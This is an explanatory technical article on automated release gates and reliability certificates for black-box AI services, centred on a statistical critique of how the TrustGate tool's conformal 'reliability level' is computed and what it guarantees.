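# Reliability certificates for black-box AI services: release gates, runtime metadata and what a single number can guarantee

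## What a reliability gate for an AI service is

A reliability gate is an automatic check that stops a new version of an AI service from reaching users if the version scores too low on a test. Software teams used release gates before they released language models. *Release Gates* (Bansal, 2018) describes a Microsoft product that moves a release to the next environment only once it meets the team's health criteria. For an AI service, the criterion is the quality of its answers to a list of test questions.

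Some newer tools reduce that quality to a single percentage, and some issue a certificate based on it. Part of the appeal is speed, because a machine can instantly compare a percentage with a minimum and nobody has to read the answers.

### One release, from code change to customer

Harness, a company that sells software-delivery tools, describes a gate for a small online shop's support agent in *Catch AI Regressions Before They Ship with AI Evals in CI/CD*. This is a vendor's account of its own product, so it is a better guide to how a gate operates than to how well gates perform.

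Customers ask the agent about topics such as payments, shipping and returns. Other programs reach it through an *endpoint*, an address where they send questions and receive the agent's answers. When a developer rewrites the agent's instructions, the change enters a pipeline for continuous integration and delivery (CI/CD), the automated sequence that tests and deploys each change. The pipeline builds the new version and installs it in a test environment. In the Harness demonstration, these steps succeeded and the service passed the usual health checks.

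Then the pipeline reached the *release gate*, an automatic check that stops a new version from going live if it fails. The gate gave the agent 32 prepared scenarios and scored each reply for relevance, task completion and toxicity. The *pass mark*, the minimum score a version needs to get through the gate, was 70%. An early run passed only about 65% of the scenarios, so the gate stopped the deployment. In one failed scenario, a customer asked when the shop would charge for an order. The agent answered "at purchase", although the shop charges at shipment. The reply scored 1.0 for relevance and 0.3 for task completion, and no crash or error message would have revealed the mistake. After the team corrected the agent's knowledge and prompts, later runs reached 75% and 78%, and the deployment continued.

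This kind of test can treat the service as a *black box*, meaning the tester uses only its inputs and outputs and has no access to the model's weights or internal probabilities. A company that rents its model from a supplier usually has no other option.

The test program passes its verdict to the pipeline as an exit code, a whole number that a program returns when it stops. In one widely used system, described in GitHub's *Setting exit codes for actions*, 0 means success and lets dependent tasks begin, while any other number means failure and makes the system skip the actions that would have followed. The pipeline uses only this code, so with a pass mark of 70%, it treats a score of 69% the same as 12%, and 71% the same as 99%.

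A version that passes can go to some customers before the rest. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines canarying as a partial, time-limited deployment of a change and its evaluation. The shop might send one customer in twenty to the new agent for a day and watch for complaints before switching everyone else. TechTarget's *Harness Agent DLC targets AI agent development gaps* reported that the product suite containing the Harness gate supports canary releases and manual approvals.

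Once the new version handles live traffic, the system can send the test result as *runtime metadata*, which is information about reliability that accompanies a live response. A program that receives the agent's answer about billing may also receive a figure such as 0.946, which came from an earlier test on other questions.

### Accuracy, consistency, availability and reliability

People use the word "reliable" for several properties, and a service can have one without the others. Suppose ten customers ask the billing question and the agent wrongly tells all ten that the shop charges at purchase. The agent's *availability* (whether the service responds) and *consistency* (whether repeated answers agree) are perfect, but its *accuracy* on this question (how often the answers are right) is zero. Now suppose five of the ten requests return an error message and the other five return the correct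 answer. The agent is accurate and consistent whenever it answers, but it is available only half the time.

Some tools measure these properties separately. CertOps, a commercial testing platform, measures availability in every run as the fraction of test requests that went through. *aicert*, a small package for services that return structured data, measures stability as the percentage of identical outputs across repeated runs. Neither metric measures correctness, so an agent that gives everyone the same wrong billing date would score very well on both.

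Reliability engineers use the term more broadly. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) defines a reliable AI system as one that performs its intended function dependably over a stated period and under stated operating conditions. In their view, a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a specification of those conditions and documented evidence. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning a limit on how severe failures are. It separates all four from raw capability, because a modest system can be highly reliable within its limits while a strong one fails erratically.

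The reliability figure on a certificate can be much narrower than this. The best documented example is in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, a preprint by Mouzouni (2026) that sets out the method behind TrustGate, an open-source tool from his company, Cohorte AI. TrustGate puts each test question to the service several times and takes the most frequent reply as the majority answer. Mouzouni's "reliability level" is, apart from a small correction, the share of questions on which the majority answer is correct. He describes the count behind the figure as closely related to the accuracy of the majority answer. If six replies to the billing question are right and the other four agree on the wrong date, that question counts as a full success, even though four customers in ten would get the wrong date. The figure doesn't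 refer to any period of time, and disagreement among the replies affects it only by changing which answer is most frequent. An engineer who read "94.6% reliable" in Pan and colleagues' sense would think it meant considerably more than it does.

### Why ordinary software tests fit badly

A conventional software test runs code on a fixed input and compares the result with the expected one. For example, a function that adds 20% tax to a price of 100 should always return 120. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a technical report by an independent researcher, argues that AI agents break two assumptions behind this practice: that the same input always produces the same output, and that a test either passes or fails.

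Developers can reduce the variation by setting a model's *temperature*, which controls the randomness in its choice of words, to zero, but this may not eliminate it. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) attributes the remaining variation to rounding in the arithmetic and to how servers group requests. Harness ran the same agent twice with the same questions and settings, and it passed 24 cases in the first run and 22 in the second. If both runs covered all 32 scenarios, the scores were 75% and just under 69%, so the unchanged agent would have met a 70% pass mark in only one of them. When asked whether the shop sold gift cards, the agent said yes in one run and no in another.

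Programmers call a test *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, and they normally treat this as a defect in the test. Bhardwaj instead treats variation as a property of the AI agent being tested, which a testing method has to measure.

Outputs can also vary without being wrong. In the experiments of *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), the model Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 different versions of the code per experiment. The versions differed in variable names, comments and layout, but all were correct. The overall success rate can also stay steady while individual results change. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5 three times on one set of 43 requirements. The overall success rate stayed close to 96% each time, although the number of valid results changed between runs for 10 of the requirements.

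The other difficulty is deciding what counts as correct. Testers call the part of a test that makes this decision the *test oracle*, and *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) notes that for many programs there is no easy way to know the right answer in advance. For AI agents, *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes correctness as often "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that several different responses to one question may be equally acceptable, and acceptability may depend on who is asking. In one Harness case, a customer asked whether the shop would take back an item without its original packaging. The agent described the returns policy but never said "No", and it scored 0.5 on both relevance and task completion. Another reviewer might have given it zero or let it pass, depending on how strict they were. The final percentage therefore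 depends partly on the reviewer, which is often itself a language model working from written criteria. Harness' *How do you actually test an AI agent?* lists this option among the product's metrics.

### Sampling error and confidence bounds

Even with a perfect judge, the score is based on only 32 questions, while customers will ask thousands. A different 32 from the same customers would have produced a somewhat different score. *Sampling error* is the gap between a sample's score and the true rate that is due to chance in which questions were drawn. It tends to shrink as the number of questions grows.

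This is different from the variation between runs, though the two are easy to confuse. A team that puts the same 32 questions to its agent ten times learns a good deal about how the agent behaves on those questions, but nothing about how it behaves on the questions the team left out.

A careful tester therefore reports a range along with the score. *CogniLoad* (2025), a benchmark paper, explains that if someone repeated the experiment many times with the same number of questions, 90% of its 90% ranges would contain the model's true accuracy. A gate needs only the bottom of such a range, called a *lower confidence bound*. A 95% lower confidence bound is calculated to fall at or below the true success rate in 95% of repetitions. The 95% describes the method over many uses, so any single bound may be wrong.

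For an agent that scores 75% on 32 questions, the lower bound is well below the 70% pass mark. With the same score on a few thousand questions, it would be only slightly below 75%. A gate that compares the raw score with the pass mark would approve the agent in both cases. The choice of formula also matters for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns in its full title against the standard approximation when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. Neither a better formula nor a longer test helps if the questions don't represent the work the agent will do. For example, a bound calculated from questions about shipping doesn't show how reliably the agent handles refunds.

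Bhardwaj estimates that a team needs roughly 100 runs per scenario to detect a ten-point drop in an agent's success rate. With 50 scenarios and a complex agent that costs \$5 to \$15 a run, one check would cost \$25,000 to \$75,000. His own 7,605 trials cost \$227, so the cost depends heavily on the type of agent.

### The gates available in 2026

The package page for Cohorte AI's *TrustGate* gives a command that a team can add to its pipeline, `trustgate certify --min-reliability 90`, which fails the build if the reliability level is below 90%. The team supplies the questions, which may come from production logs, a public benchmark or another language model. It then uses a human expert, an existing answer key or an automated judge to determine which answers are right. TrustGate can also wrap the live service and attach the reliability level to each response.

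CertOps, a pre-release in the version described here, runs tests that the customer defines and rejects the system if any blocking test fails. It distinguishes a rejected system from a test that produced no result, for instance because the connection timed out. TrustGate instead returns the same exit code, 1, for a score below the minimum, a configuration error or a failure during the run, according to Cohorte AI's *CLI Reference*.

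| Tool | Score meets the pass mark | Score falls short | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohorte AI's TrustGate | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| CertOps | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| *aicert* | 0 | 2 | 3 or 4 |

On GitHub, any nonzero exit code stops the build, so the distinction between nonzero codes doesn't affect what ships. It helps the engineer decide whether to repair the agent or the network, but she has to know which tool she is using, since code 2 means "no verdict" in one tool and "below the threshold" in another.

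Harness sells its gate as a step in its own pipeline product, next to the build and deploy steps. According to Harness' *Ship AI Agents You Can Trust* (2026), which invited customers to a beta in July, teams can make a set of tests blocking or advisory and apply the same metrics to live conversations after release.

Other designs allow more than two outcomes. The gate in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) promotes a version that meets every threshold, rejects one that falls far short on any of them, and holds a near miss for engineers to examine. Bhardwaj adds an "inconclusive" verdict for tests with too few runs for a decision. Some rules require a perfect pass rate. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* requires every case that tests a safety rule to succeed in all of three to five repeated trials. In a course example from Anthropic, a single failed check blocks a change because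 a log contains a customer's name and phone number.

Several of these tools use the language of certification. A *certificate* here is a record that a particular system reached a particular result on a particular test. CertOps lets a team issue a "Certificate of Conformity" that outsiders can verify without logging in. The customer uploads the test questions and writes the thresholds, although the word "certificate" may suggest an independent inspector. With TrustGate, the team that wants to release the service can run the whole procedure itself.

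Suppose the shop's agent passes the gate. The engineer sees exit code 0, her manager sees a certificate, and a customer who asks when the shop will charge her card sees an answer with a percentage beside it. What can each conclude from the pass?

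## How the reliability level is calculated

How a pass can be interpreted depends first on how the tool calculated its number. Mouzouni's procedure for TrustGate requires a list of calibration questions, which have checked answers, and permission to ask each one several times. TrustGate then calculates its number by counting, sorting and dividing.

### From ten replies to one score

Suppose the shop certifies its support agent with TrustGate. The tool sends each calibration question to the agent K times, as separate requests, so no reply can influence the next. Cohorte AI's *API Reference* lists K = 10 and a temperature of 0.7 as the defaults. Cohorte AI's *Frequently Asked Questions* says a temperature near zero would defeat the purpose.

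The next step, *canonicalization*, treats differently worded answers with the same meaning as one answer. For example, "42", "42.0" and "The answer is 42" all become 42. A fixed rule can do this for numbers and multiple-choice letters. For free text, the tool needs another language model or a numerical measure of how similar two replies are in meaning, and both can group answers wrongly.

The tool then ranks the answers by how often they appear. Ten replies to the billing question might include "at shipment" six times, "at purchase" three times and "on delivery" once. The question's score is the rank of the correct answer. Here it is 1, because "at shipment" is correct and ranks first. If the shop charged at purchase, the score would be 2. If the correct answer never appeared among the ten replies, the score would be infinite.

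If the team has no answer key, a reviewer picks the correct answer from the agent's candidates. Cohorte AI's *Concepts*, which explains the method for readers without a statistics background, says the reviewer sees the candidates in random order and isn't told how often the agent gave each one, so their popularity can't sway the choice.

The winning answer's margin doesn't affect the score, but ties need a separate rule. Mouzouni breaks them at random, while the *API Reference* lists tied answers alphabetically. In one example from *Concepts*, "Aspirin" and "Ibuprofen" each get four replies out of ten, the reviewer picks ibuprofen, and the question scores 2. Under the alphabetical rule, the same tie would have scored 1 if the reviewer had picked aspirin.

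### From the scores to a single percentage

With n calibration questions there are n scores, which the tool sorts from smallest to largest. The user chooses α, the share of failures she will tolerate. The tool calculates

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean "round up to a whole number", and reads off the k-th smallest score. Mouzouni calls this value M\*. It is the number of top answers to keep for each new question so that the kept set contains a correct answer with probability at least 1 − α, provided the new questions resemble the old ones.

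In an example with nine calibration questions, the agent's most frequent answer is correct on seven, its second most frequent answer is correct on one, and the correct answer never appears on the last. The sorted scores are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, ∞.

| Tolerated failures (α) | k | k-th smallest score | Answers to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7 | 1 | the top answer |
| 0.2 | 8 | 2 | the top two |
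| 0.1 | 9 | ∞ | no finite number is enough |

The formula uses ten rather than nine because it includes the customer's next question. If that question is of the same kind as the others, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places in the sorted list, so the chance that its score is no higher than the seventh smallest is at least seven in ten.

The *reliability level* is the highest value of 1 − α at which the top answer alone is enough. In the example, M\* stays at 1 as long as k is no more than 7, so the level is 7/10, or 70%. The general formula, which *Concepts* cites as Definition 2.4 of the preprint, is

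$$\text{reliability level} = \frac{\text{calibration questions whose majority answer is correct}}{n+1}$$

The reliability level is ordinary accuracy with a small deduction. The majority answer was right on 7 of the 9 questions, and multiplying 7/9 by n/(n+1), where n is the number of questions, gives 7/10. The deduction shrinks as n grows. Mouzouni's figure of 94.6% for GPT-4.1 on school mathematics is 474/501, based on 500 calibration questions. The plain accuracy was 474/500, or 94.8%.

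The second-place answer in the example does not affect the level. If the agent had never found the correct answer to that question either, M\* at α = 0.2 would have been infinite instead of 2, but the level would still be 70%.

The deduction matters more when the list of questions is short. Cohorte AI gives a minimum of 100 questions, half for calibration and half held back to check the result. With 50 calibration questions, each one moves the level by about two points, and even a faultless service can't score above 50/51, or 98.0%. In an illustration of a service that gets 49 out of 50 right, *Concepts* mistakenly divides 49 by "49 + 1" and reports 98.0%. The formula printed just above it gives 49/51, or 96.1%.

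Cohorte AI also publishes a second definition that doesn't match the first. The *API Reference* describes the reliability level as the largest 1 − α for which coverage holds on the held-back questions. *Coverage* is the probability that a set of candidate answers contains a correct one. Here the set is the top M\* answers, and M\* can be more than one. If the agent in the example reached 80% coverage with its top two answers, it could earn a level of 80% by this definition and 70% by the first. The default settings include only five values of α, so with them the second definition can return only 99%, 95%, 90%, 85% or 80%. The 94.6% in Cohorte AI's sample report isn't one of these values, but it fits the first definition, which the rest of this account uses.

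### Why ask the same question ten times

The most frequent of several answers is often better than a single answer. Suppose the agent gives the correct answer to a question with probability p in each reply, and p is above one half. The majority answer can be wrong only if the correct answer gets half of the replies or fewer, and that becomes less likely as K grows. Mouzouni uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, to bound the risk:

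$$P(\text{majority answer is wrong}) \le e^{-2K(p-1/2)^2}$$

To reduce this bound to δ, the tester needs at least ln(1/δ) / (2(p − 1/2)²) replies. In the preprint's example, p is 0.7 and the tester accepts a 1% risk (δ = 0.01), so K must be at least 58 replies.

That is far more than the default of ten, but the bound is cautious. At p = 0.7 and K = 10, it allows an error rate of up to 45%. An exact calculation gives just under 10%, even when all the wrong replies agree and a coin toss settles ties. Ten replies therefore cut the risk of error to about a third of the 30% risk from a single reply.

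The same arithmetic makes a majority vote less accurate than a single reply when the agent is usually wrong. Suppose the shop's help pages contain an outdated payment policy, and the agent says "at purchase" in 70% of its replies and "at shipment", the correct answer, in the other 30%. A customer who asks once has a 30% chance of getting the correct answer. With a majority vote, the chance falls to about 10% for ten replies and almost zero for a hundred. Mouzouni calls this a "stable hallucination" and warns that additional samples make the wrong answer look more certain. Agreement among the replies can't reveal the error, but the checked answers do, because the question gets a score of 2.

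A probability above one half is sufficient but not necessary. If 40% of the replies are correct and the rest split evenly between three mistakes, the correct answer still tends to be the most common. An error becomes entrenched only when one particular wrong answer comes up more often than the right one.

Canonicalization, which groups different wordings of the same answer, can make the correct answer the most common one. If the agent words the correct answer in three ways, each in 20% of its replies, and repeats one mistake in the other 40%, the mistake would be the most common answer without grouping. Grouping the three wordings raises the correct answer's share to 60%.

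The bound also assumes that the replies are independent, which may not be true if, for example, the supplier changes the model during the test or processes the requests in batches. Mouzouni estimates that K replies with correlation ρ are equivalent to K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, ten replies carry about as much information as three or four independent ones.

### What the experiments found

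Mouzouni ran the procedure on five public benchmarks. HumanEval has 164 programming tasks, TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and GSM8K has 1,319 school mathematics problems. The other two were a set of 1,000 four-option questions from MMLU, which spans 57 academic subjects, and a film-recommendation task from BigBench. From each benchmark he used at most 500 questions for calibration and the same number for testing. The preprint lists 500 items for the BigBench task, but he used only 250. All main results use ten replies per question at a temperature of 0.7.

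For GPT-4.1, the only model with a reliability level on all five benchmarks, the levels can be set against the accuracy of the majority answer on the held-back questions:

| Benchmark | Calibration questions | Reliability level | Accuracy on held-back questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 408 | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| GSM8K | 500 | 94.6% | 95.6% |
| MMLU | 500 | 83.4% | 79.8% |
| BigBench | 125 | 75.4% | 76.8% |
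| HumanEval | 82 | 69.9% | 64.6% |

The reliability level was higher than the accuracy the model then achieved, by about five points on HumanEval and nearly four on MMLU. The model was the same, so these gaps are sampling error, and the n/(n+1) deduction is much too small to cover them. A revised abstract of the preprint adds one-sided 95% lower confidence bounds, which are between 1.5 and 8.5 points below the levels.

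Four other models were tested on two or three benchmarks each, bringing the total to fifteen model-benchmark combinations. The lowest level was 66.5%, for GPT-4.1-nano on MMLU. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 66.7% on the same questions and Mistral Small 24B scored 77.8%. The preprint claims that less capable models within each family are less reliable, but GPT-4.1-mini scored 96.0% on GSM8K and the larger GPT-4.1 scored 94.6%. Those levels correspond to 481 and 474 correct majority answers, and a difference of seven in 500 could easily be chance.

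A single question can change M\*, as GPT-4.1-nano's result on GSM8K shows. The model's reliability level was 89.8% (450/501). At α = 0.1, k is 451, so one more correct answer would have given the model an M\* of 1. When Mouzouni divided the questions at random 100 times, M\* was 1 in 82 of the divisions and 2 in the other 18. He recommends the reliability level over M\* in such cases because one question changes the level by only about 0.2 percentage points.

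Asking each question ten times helped less than the theory might suggest. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1's error rate was 6.4% with one reply per question and 4.6% with the majority of ten, or nine fewer errors in 500 questions. On TruthfulQA it fell from 3.4% to 2.4%, or about four fewer errors in 409 questions. On the other three benchmarks it fell by 0.8 to 1.3 points. Most of the mistakes were therefore the stable kind, which a vote can't remove. For these tasks, a team that asked each question only once would have got nearly the same percentage at a tenth of the price.

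Mouzouni also tested GPT-5 mini without its extended reasoning, and it was less accurate per reply than GPT-4.1 on all five benchmarks. He concludes that a reliability level applies to a model together with its settings. A team that switches extended reasoning on or off would need a new certificate.

The evidence is narrower than the preprint's title, which refers to AI agents, because every benchmark asks a self-contained question and grades one reply. Mouzouni leaves conversations with several turns to future work. Newer models have replaced all those he tested, so the levels demonstrate the method but are not a useful guide to what to buy. The five benchmarks are public, and he acknowledges that the models may have seen the questions in training. No independent replication appears to exist. According to the preprint, the repository of code and saved replies is private during review, with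 access on request, which makes replication harder.

### The comparison with an automated judge

Mouzouni also compared his method with a cheaper one, in which an automated judge (GPT-4.1 at temperature zero) gives a single verdict on each reply. In his February 2026 text, he reports 96.2% for the judge on MMLU and 98.6% on GSM8K, and concludes that the judge did better than his own method on these two tasks because their answers are unambiguous.

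The high MMLU figure reflects the judge's leniency. A reply counted as correct if the judge scored it 0.5 or more, so 96.2% seems to be the share of replies that the judge approved. That means it rejected only 19 of 500. GPT-4.1's single replies were wrong on 106 of the 500 questions (21.2%). Even if all 19 rejected replies were wrong, the judge approved at least 87 of the 106 wrong answers, or 82%.

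The revised abstract reaches a similar conclusion, reporting as a negative finding that a judge called once approves between 38% and 94% of incorrect answers. This matters to anyone who calibrates with TrustGate's `--auto-judge` option instead of a human reviewer.

On BigBench, the conformal method scored 79.2% and the judge 73.6%, and calling the judge 20 times per question didn't close the gap. But the 79.2% is coverage with up to two answers kept per question, while the judge assessed only one answer. The majority answer alone was right 76.8% of the time. With 125 test questions, the confidence intervals overlap.

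### What it costs, and whether stopping early helps

Mouzouni estimates that generating twenty GPT-4.1 replies to every question in the five benchmarks, about 65,000 replies in all, would cost \$168. He deliberately assumed long replies and puts the real cost at a third or a quarter of that. For a team's own test of 500 questions with ten replies each, Cohorte AI estimates \$50 to \$100 with GPT-4.1 and \$1 to \$5 with GPT-4.1-nano. The same test would cost \$25,000 to \$75,000 for a complex agent that takes many steps, at the \$5 to \$15 a run that Bhardwaj assumes. Human labour is extra, but Cohorte AI's page for its *theaios-trustgate* package says an expert can review 50 items in ten minutes, or twelve seconds each.

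To save money, the tool can stop asking a question once the winner is clear. The preprint's rule looks at the margin after k replies, meaning the leading answer's share minus the runner-up's share. Sampling stops when

$$\text{margin} > \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2Ck^2/\delta)}{k}}$$

where C is the number of different answers and δ is the accepted risk of having picked the wrong leader. Mouzouni set δ to 0.05 and allowed at most 20 replies. He reported that the rule cut the average to between 9.7 and 11.1 replies, depending on the benchmark, a saving of 45% to 52% with almost no change in coverage.

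The rule as printed can't have done this. A margin is never greater than 1, its value when all replies agree. Even with only one possible answer, the right-hand side is 1.29 after ten replies and still just above 1 after 19. It first drops below 1 at the twentieth reply, which is too late to save any replies. With two possible answers, it doesn't drop below 1 until the 21st.

TrustGate's documentation describes a different rule. According to Cohorte AI, the tool compares the leading answer's share with one half, and stops when

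$$\text{leading share} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2k}} > \frac{1}{2}$$

Under the documented rule, at the default δ of 0.05, a unanimous question can stop after eight replies, and a question with one dissenting reply after twelve at the earliest. If most questions are unanimous and the limit is 20, an average of about ten replies is plausible, which would fit the reported savings. However, the preprint attributes its results to the printed theorem and never mentions the documented rule, so the match only hints that this rule was used. The documented rule also has no equivalent of the printed version's k² term, which accounts for checking the result again after every reply. Without such a term, δ no longer limits the total risk across all the checks.

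The user's savings are smaller than the experiment's because the default limit is ten replies. The documented rule requires at least eight, so it can save at most 20%. *Concepts* says that easy questions stop after three to five replies, but the rule on the same page doesn't allow this. Even at a looser δ of 0.10, the minimum is six. The package page also underestimates the number of requests. For 120 questions at K = 10, it estimates 600, but the rule requires at least 960. At K = 3, it estimates 180, or one and a half replies per question.

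Mouzouni has since dropped the claim that certified early stopping saves around 50%, which appeared in an earlier abstract reproduced on the listing site OpenTrain AI. The revised abstract says that it saves no samples at typical budgets. The cost table in the February text already showed a smaller saving for GPT-4.1, from \$168 to \$125, or about 26%.

The tool could use a much simpler rule and stop once six of ten planned replies agree, because the other four can't overturn the result. It would report exactly the same reliability level and save money by sending 40% fewer requests on every question where the first six replies agree.

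### Where the method comes from

Both halves of the procedure are older than TrustGate. The vote comes from self-consistency, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022 to get better answers. In their method, a model reasons through a problem several times and the user receives the most common final answer. Mouzouni instead uses the vote to measure reliability, and a service that passes the gate may then send each customer a single reply without taking a vote.

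The sorting and the n + 1 come from conformal prediction, which he credits to a 2005 book by Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer. Conformal prediction can use almost any score of how surprising a correct answer is to build a set of candidates that contains the correct answer with a known probability. His contribution is to use the correct answer's rank in the vote as the score, which suits a black box because it can be computed without the model's internal probabilities.

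Other scores keep more of the information in the vote. One that Mouzouni tried, LAC, subtracts the correct answer's share of the replies from 1, so a narrow win scores worse than a unanimous one. With a coverage target of 90%, LAC's answer sets for GPT-4.1-nano on GSM8K averaged 1.02 answers per question and reached 92.4% coverage, while the ranking method's sets averaged 1.35 and reached 96.0%. Mouzouni prefers the ranking method because it leaves a wider safety margin when there are only ten or twenty replies to count.

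Newer research extends both ideas. Mouzouni cites *Certified Self-Consistency* by Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), which seeks statistical guarantees for self-consistency in language models. Instead of taking a vote, other recent work converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures how widely the replies spread. This measurement requires neither grouping nor checked answers, and it is then used as the input to a conformal procedure.

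A more basic restriction of standard conformal prediction is that the user has to fix α before she sees the scores. This matters for TrustGate because the tool computes its reliability level, a value of 1 − α, from the scores. Etienne Gauthier, a researcher at the French institute Inria, uses *e-values*, a way of measuring statistical evidence, to move beyond guarantees that have to be specified in advance.

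## What the statistical guarantee promises

The proof behind Cohorte AI's tool establishes a narrower claim than the documentation makes. According to the documentation, a reliability level of 94.6% means that the top answer is correct for "at least 94.6% of questions", and the package page calls the result "a mathematical proof". The proof also depends on conditions that are much easier to meet on a benchmark than in a shop.

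### The coverage theorem

Take n calibration questions and one more question that a customer will ask later. The team fixes α, the share of failures it tolerates, and TrustGate computes M\*, the number of top answers to keep. Mouzouni's central theorem states that if all n + 1 questions, with their correct answers, are exchangeable, then

$$P(\text{the top } M^* \text{ answers to the new question include a correct one}) \ge 1-\alpha$$

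*Exchangeability* means that the calibration questions and the new one could swap places without changing their joint distribution. Random draws from a single pool satisfy it.

The proof generalizes the argument from the nine-question example. The new question's score falls among the k lowest of all n + 1 with probability at least k/(n + 1), and because the formula for k rounds up, that probability is at least 1 − α. The argument does not depend on how good the agent is or what kind of mistakes it makes. Even a useless agent satisfies the theorem, because its M\* is infinite.

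As *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) explains, the probability is an average over the calibration set, the new question and its answer. It therefore describes the procedure before anyone has drawn a question, and a team that already has its 50 questions can't apply it directly to the number it got.

If no two scores are equal, the theorem also guarantees that coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1). Mouzouni relies on this when he describes the method as exactly calibrated, and when he argues that 19 calibration questions are enough to beat an automated judge with a five-point bias, since 1/(19 + 1) is 5%. Cohorte AI's *Getting Your Questions* likewise states that the "coverage gap" is at most 2% with 50 questions. But TrustGate's scores are ranks, and most of them are 1, so nearly all tie. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1's coverage was 97.6% against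 a target of 90%. That is 7.6 points over the target, while the formula would allow about a quarter of a point.

The 1/(n + 1) term also doesn't measure how far a test score may be from the agent's true accuracy. If the majority answer is right on 90% of all questions, a score based on 19 of them has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

### A level chosen after seeing the scores

The team is supposed to fix α in advance, but TrustGate uses the scores to choose the α that sets the reliability level. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla (2023), in *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction*, treat this kind of choice as selection bias and warn that the usual coverage guarantee no longer holds. Mouzouni applies the theorem at the chosen α anyway and concludes that the reliability level is a lower bound on how often the majority answer will be right.

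That is true on average. Let q be the share of all questions in the pool that the majority answer gets right. In a test of n questions it gets nq right on average, so the average reliability level is

$$\frac{nq}{n+1} < q$$

Individual results can still be well above q. Suppose q is 90% and the team tests 50 questions. The level exceeds 90% whenever the agent gets 46 or more right, which happens in 43% of tests. With 500 questions, the level exceeds 90% in about 48% of tests, because the deduction shrinks faster than the sampling error. By contrast, a 95% lower confidence bound exceeds the true rate in at most 5% of tests.

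| Majority answers correct | Reliability level | One-sided 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 46 of 50 | 90.2% | 82.6% |
| 50 of 50 | 98.0% | 94.2% |
| 474 of 500 | 94.6% | 92.9% |

An agent whose true rate was only 82.6% would still get 46 or more questions right in one test out of twenty, and a gate with a pass mark of 90% would then let it through.

Statisticians have studied the difference between these two columns for conformal methods in general. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes how coverage varies between calibration sets when α is fixed in advance. In the worst case, coverage follows a Beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with variance α(1 − α)/(n + 2). For a 90% target, the standard deviation is 4.2 points with 50 questions and 1.3 points with 500. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that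 the ordinary guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution. The lower tail shows how often a team will draw a misleading calibration set.

The formula in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) gives the exact distribution of plausible success rates. With 50 questions and a 90% target, it is Beta(46, 5), which has a mean of 46/51, or 90.2%, and a fifth percentile of 82.6%. These are the two figures in the first row of the table. The reliability level is therefore in the middle of the range of plausible success rates, and "at least" should describe the lower end.

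The best defence of the reliability level comes from newer work on choosing α after seeing the data. In *Backward Conformal Prediction*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025) fix the number of answers to keep and let α follow from the data. TrustGate does the same with the number fixed at one. They guarantee, up to an approximation, that coverage is at least 1 minus the *average* α. They note that a guarantee based on the observed α would need further assumptions.

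Their method rests on a condition from *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025): the true failure rate divided by the reported one must average no more than 1. The reliability level satisfies this too, if the questions are independent draws. With F wrong majority answers out of n, the reported failure rate is (F + 1)/(n + 1). If the true rate is f, then

$$E\left[\frac{f}{(F+1)/(n+1)}\right] = 1-(1-f)^{n+1} < 1$$

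This gives some justification for the reported level, but little assurance about any one certificate. The condition implies only that the true failure rate is twenty or more times the reported rate in at most 5% of tests. For 46 correct answers out of 50, the reported failure rate is 9.8%, and twenty times that is more than 100%, so this bound doesn't rule out any possible failure rate.

Sarkar and Kuchibhotla offer a stronger fix, a guarantee that holds for every α at once, so the user can choose α afterwards. But with 50 questions, the simplest version subtracts 19 points from the observed share, lowering 92% to 73%. TrustGate doesn't need a guarantee for every α because it checks only whether the top answer is right, and an ordinary binomial bound (82.6% here) is enough for that. The team could improve the bound by adding the 50 questions TrustGate already holds back for checking, since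 the calibration doesn't affect which answer wins the vote. If the agent got 92 of the 100 right, the bound would rise to 86.0%.

### Questions from the same source

Mouzouni and Cohorte AI describe the guarantee as "distribution-free", meaning that the theorem holds for any distribution of questions, provided that the calibration questions and the customers' questions come from the same one. *Getting Your Questions* suggests several sources of calibration questions, which differ greatly in how well they meet this condition.

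Production logs come closest, because real customers wrote the questions. Cohorte AI advises sampling them at random, as exchangeability requires. It also advises removing duplicates, which can make the sample unrepresentative. Suppose the shop's log holds 1,000 requests. In 400 of them, customers ask when the shop will charge their card, and the agent's majority answer is wrong. The other 600 are all different, and the majority answer is right for 570 of them, so customers would receive a correct majority answer 57% of the time. After deduplication, the list has 601 questions, and the majority answer is right for 570 of them, or 94.8%.

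Removing duplicates saves an expert from reviewing the same question 400 times. The team can keep one copy, record how often the question occurred and weight the result by that count. Cohorte AI also encourages teams to add the hard cases they worry about. This usually lowers the score, which is the safer direction, but the score no longer estimates the success rate on real traffic.

A team without logs can ask a language model to write the questions. Cohorte AI suggests prompting for a list of easy questions, hard questions and edge cases that represents production traffic, which the model has never seen. A second prompt supplies 20 real questions and requests 80 more on topics and in phrasings that the 20 don't cover, so four-fifths of the list will differ from the real sample by design.

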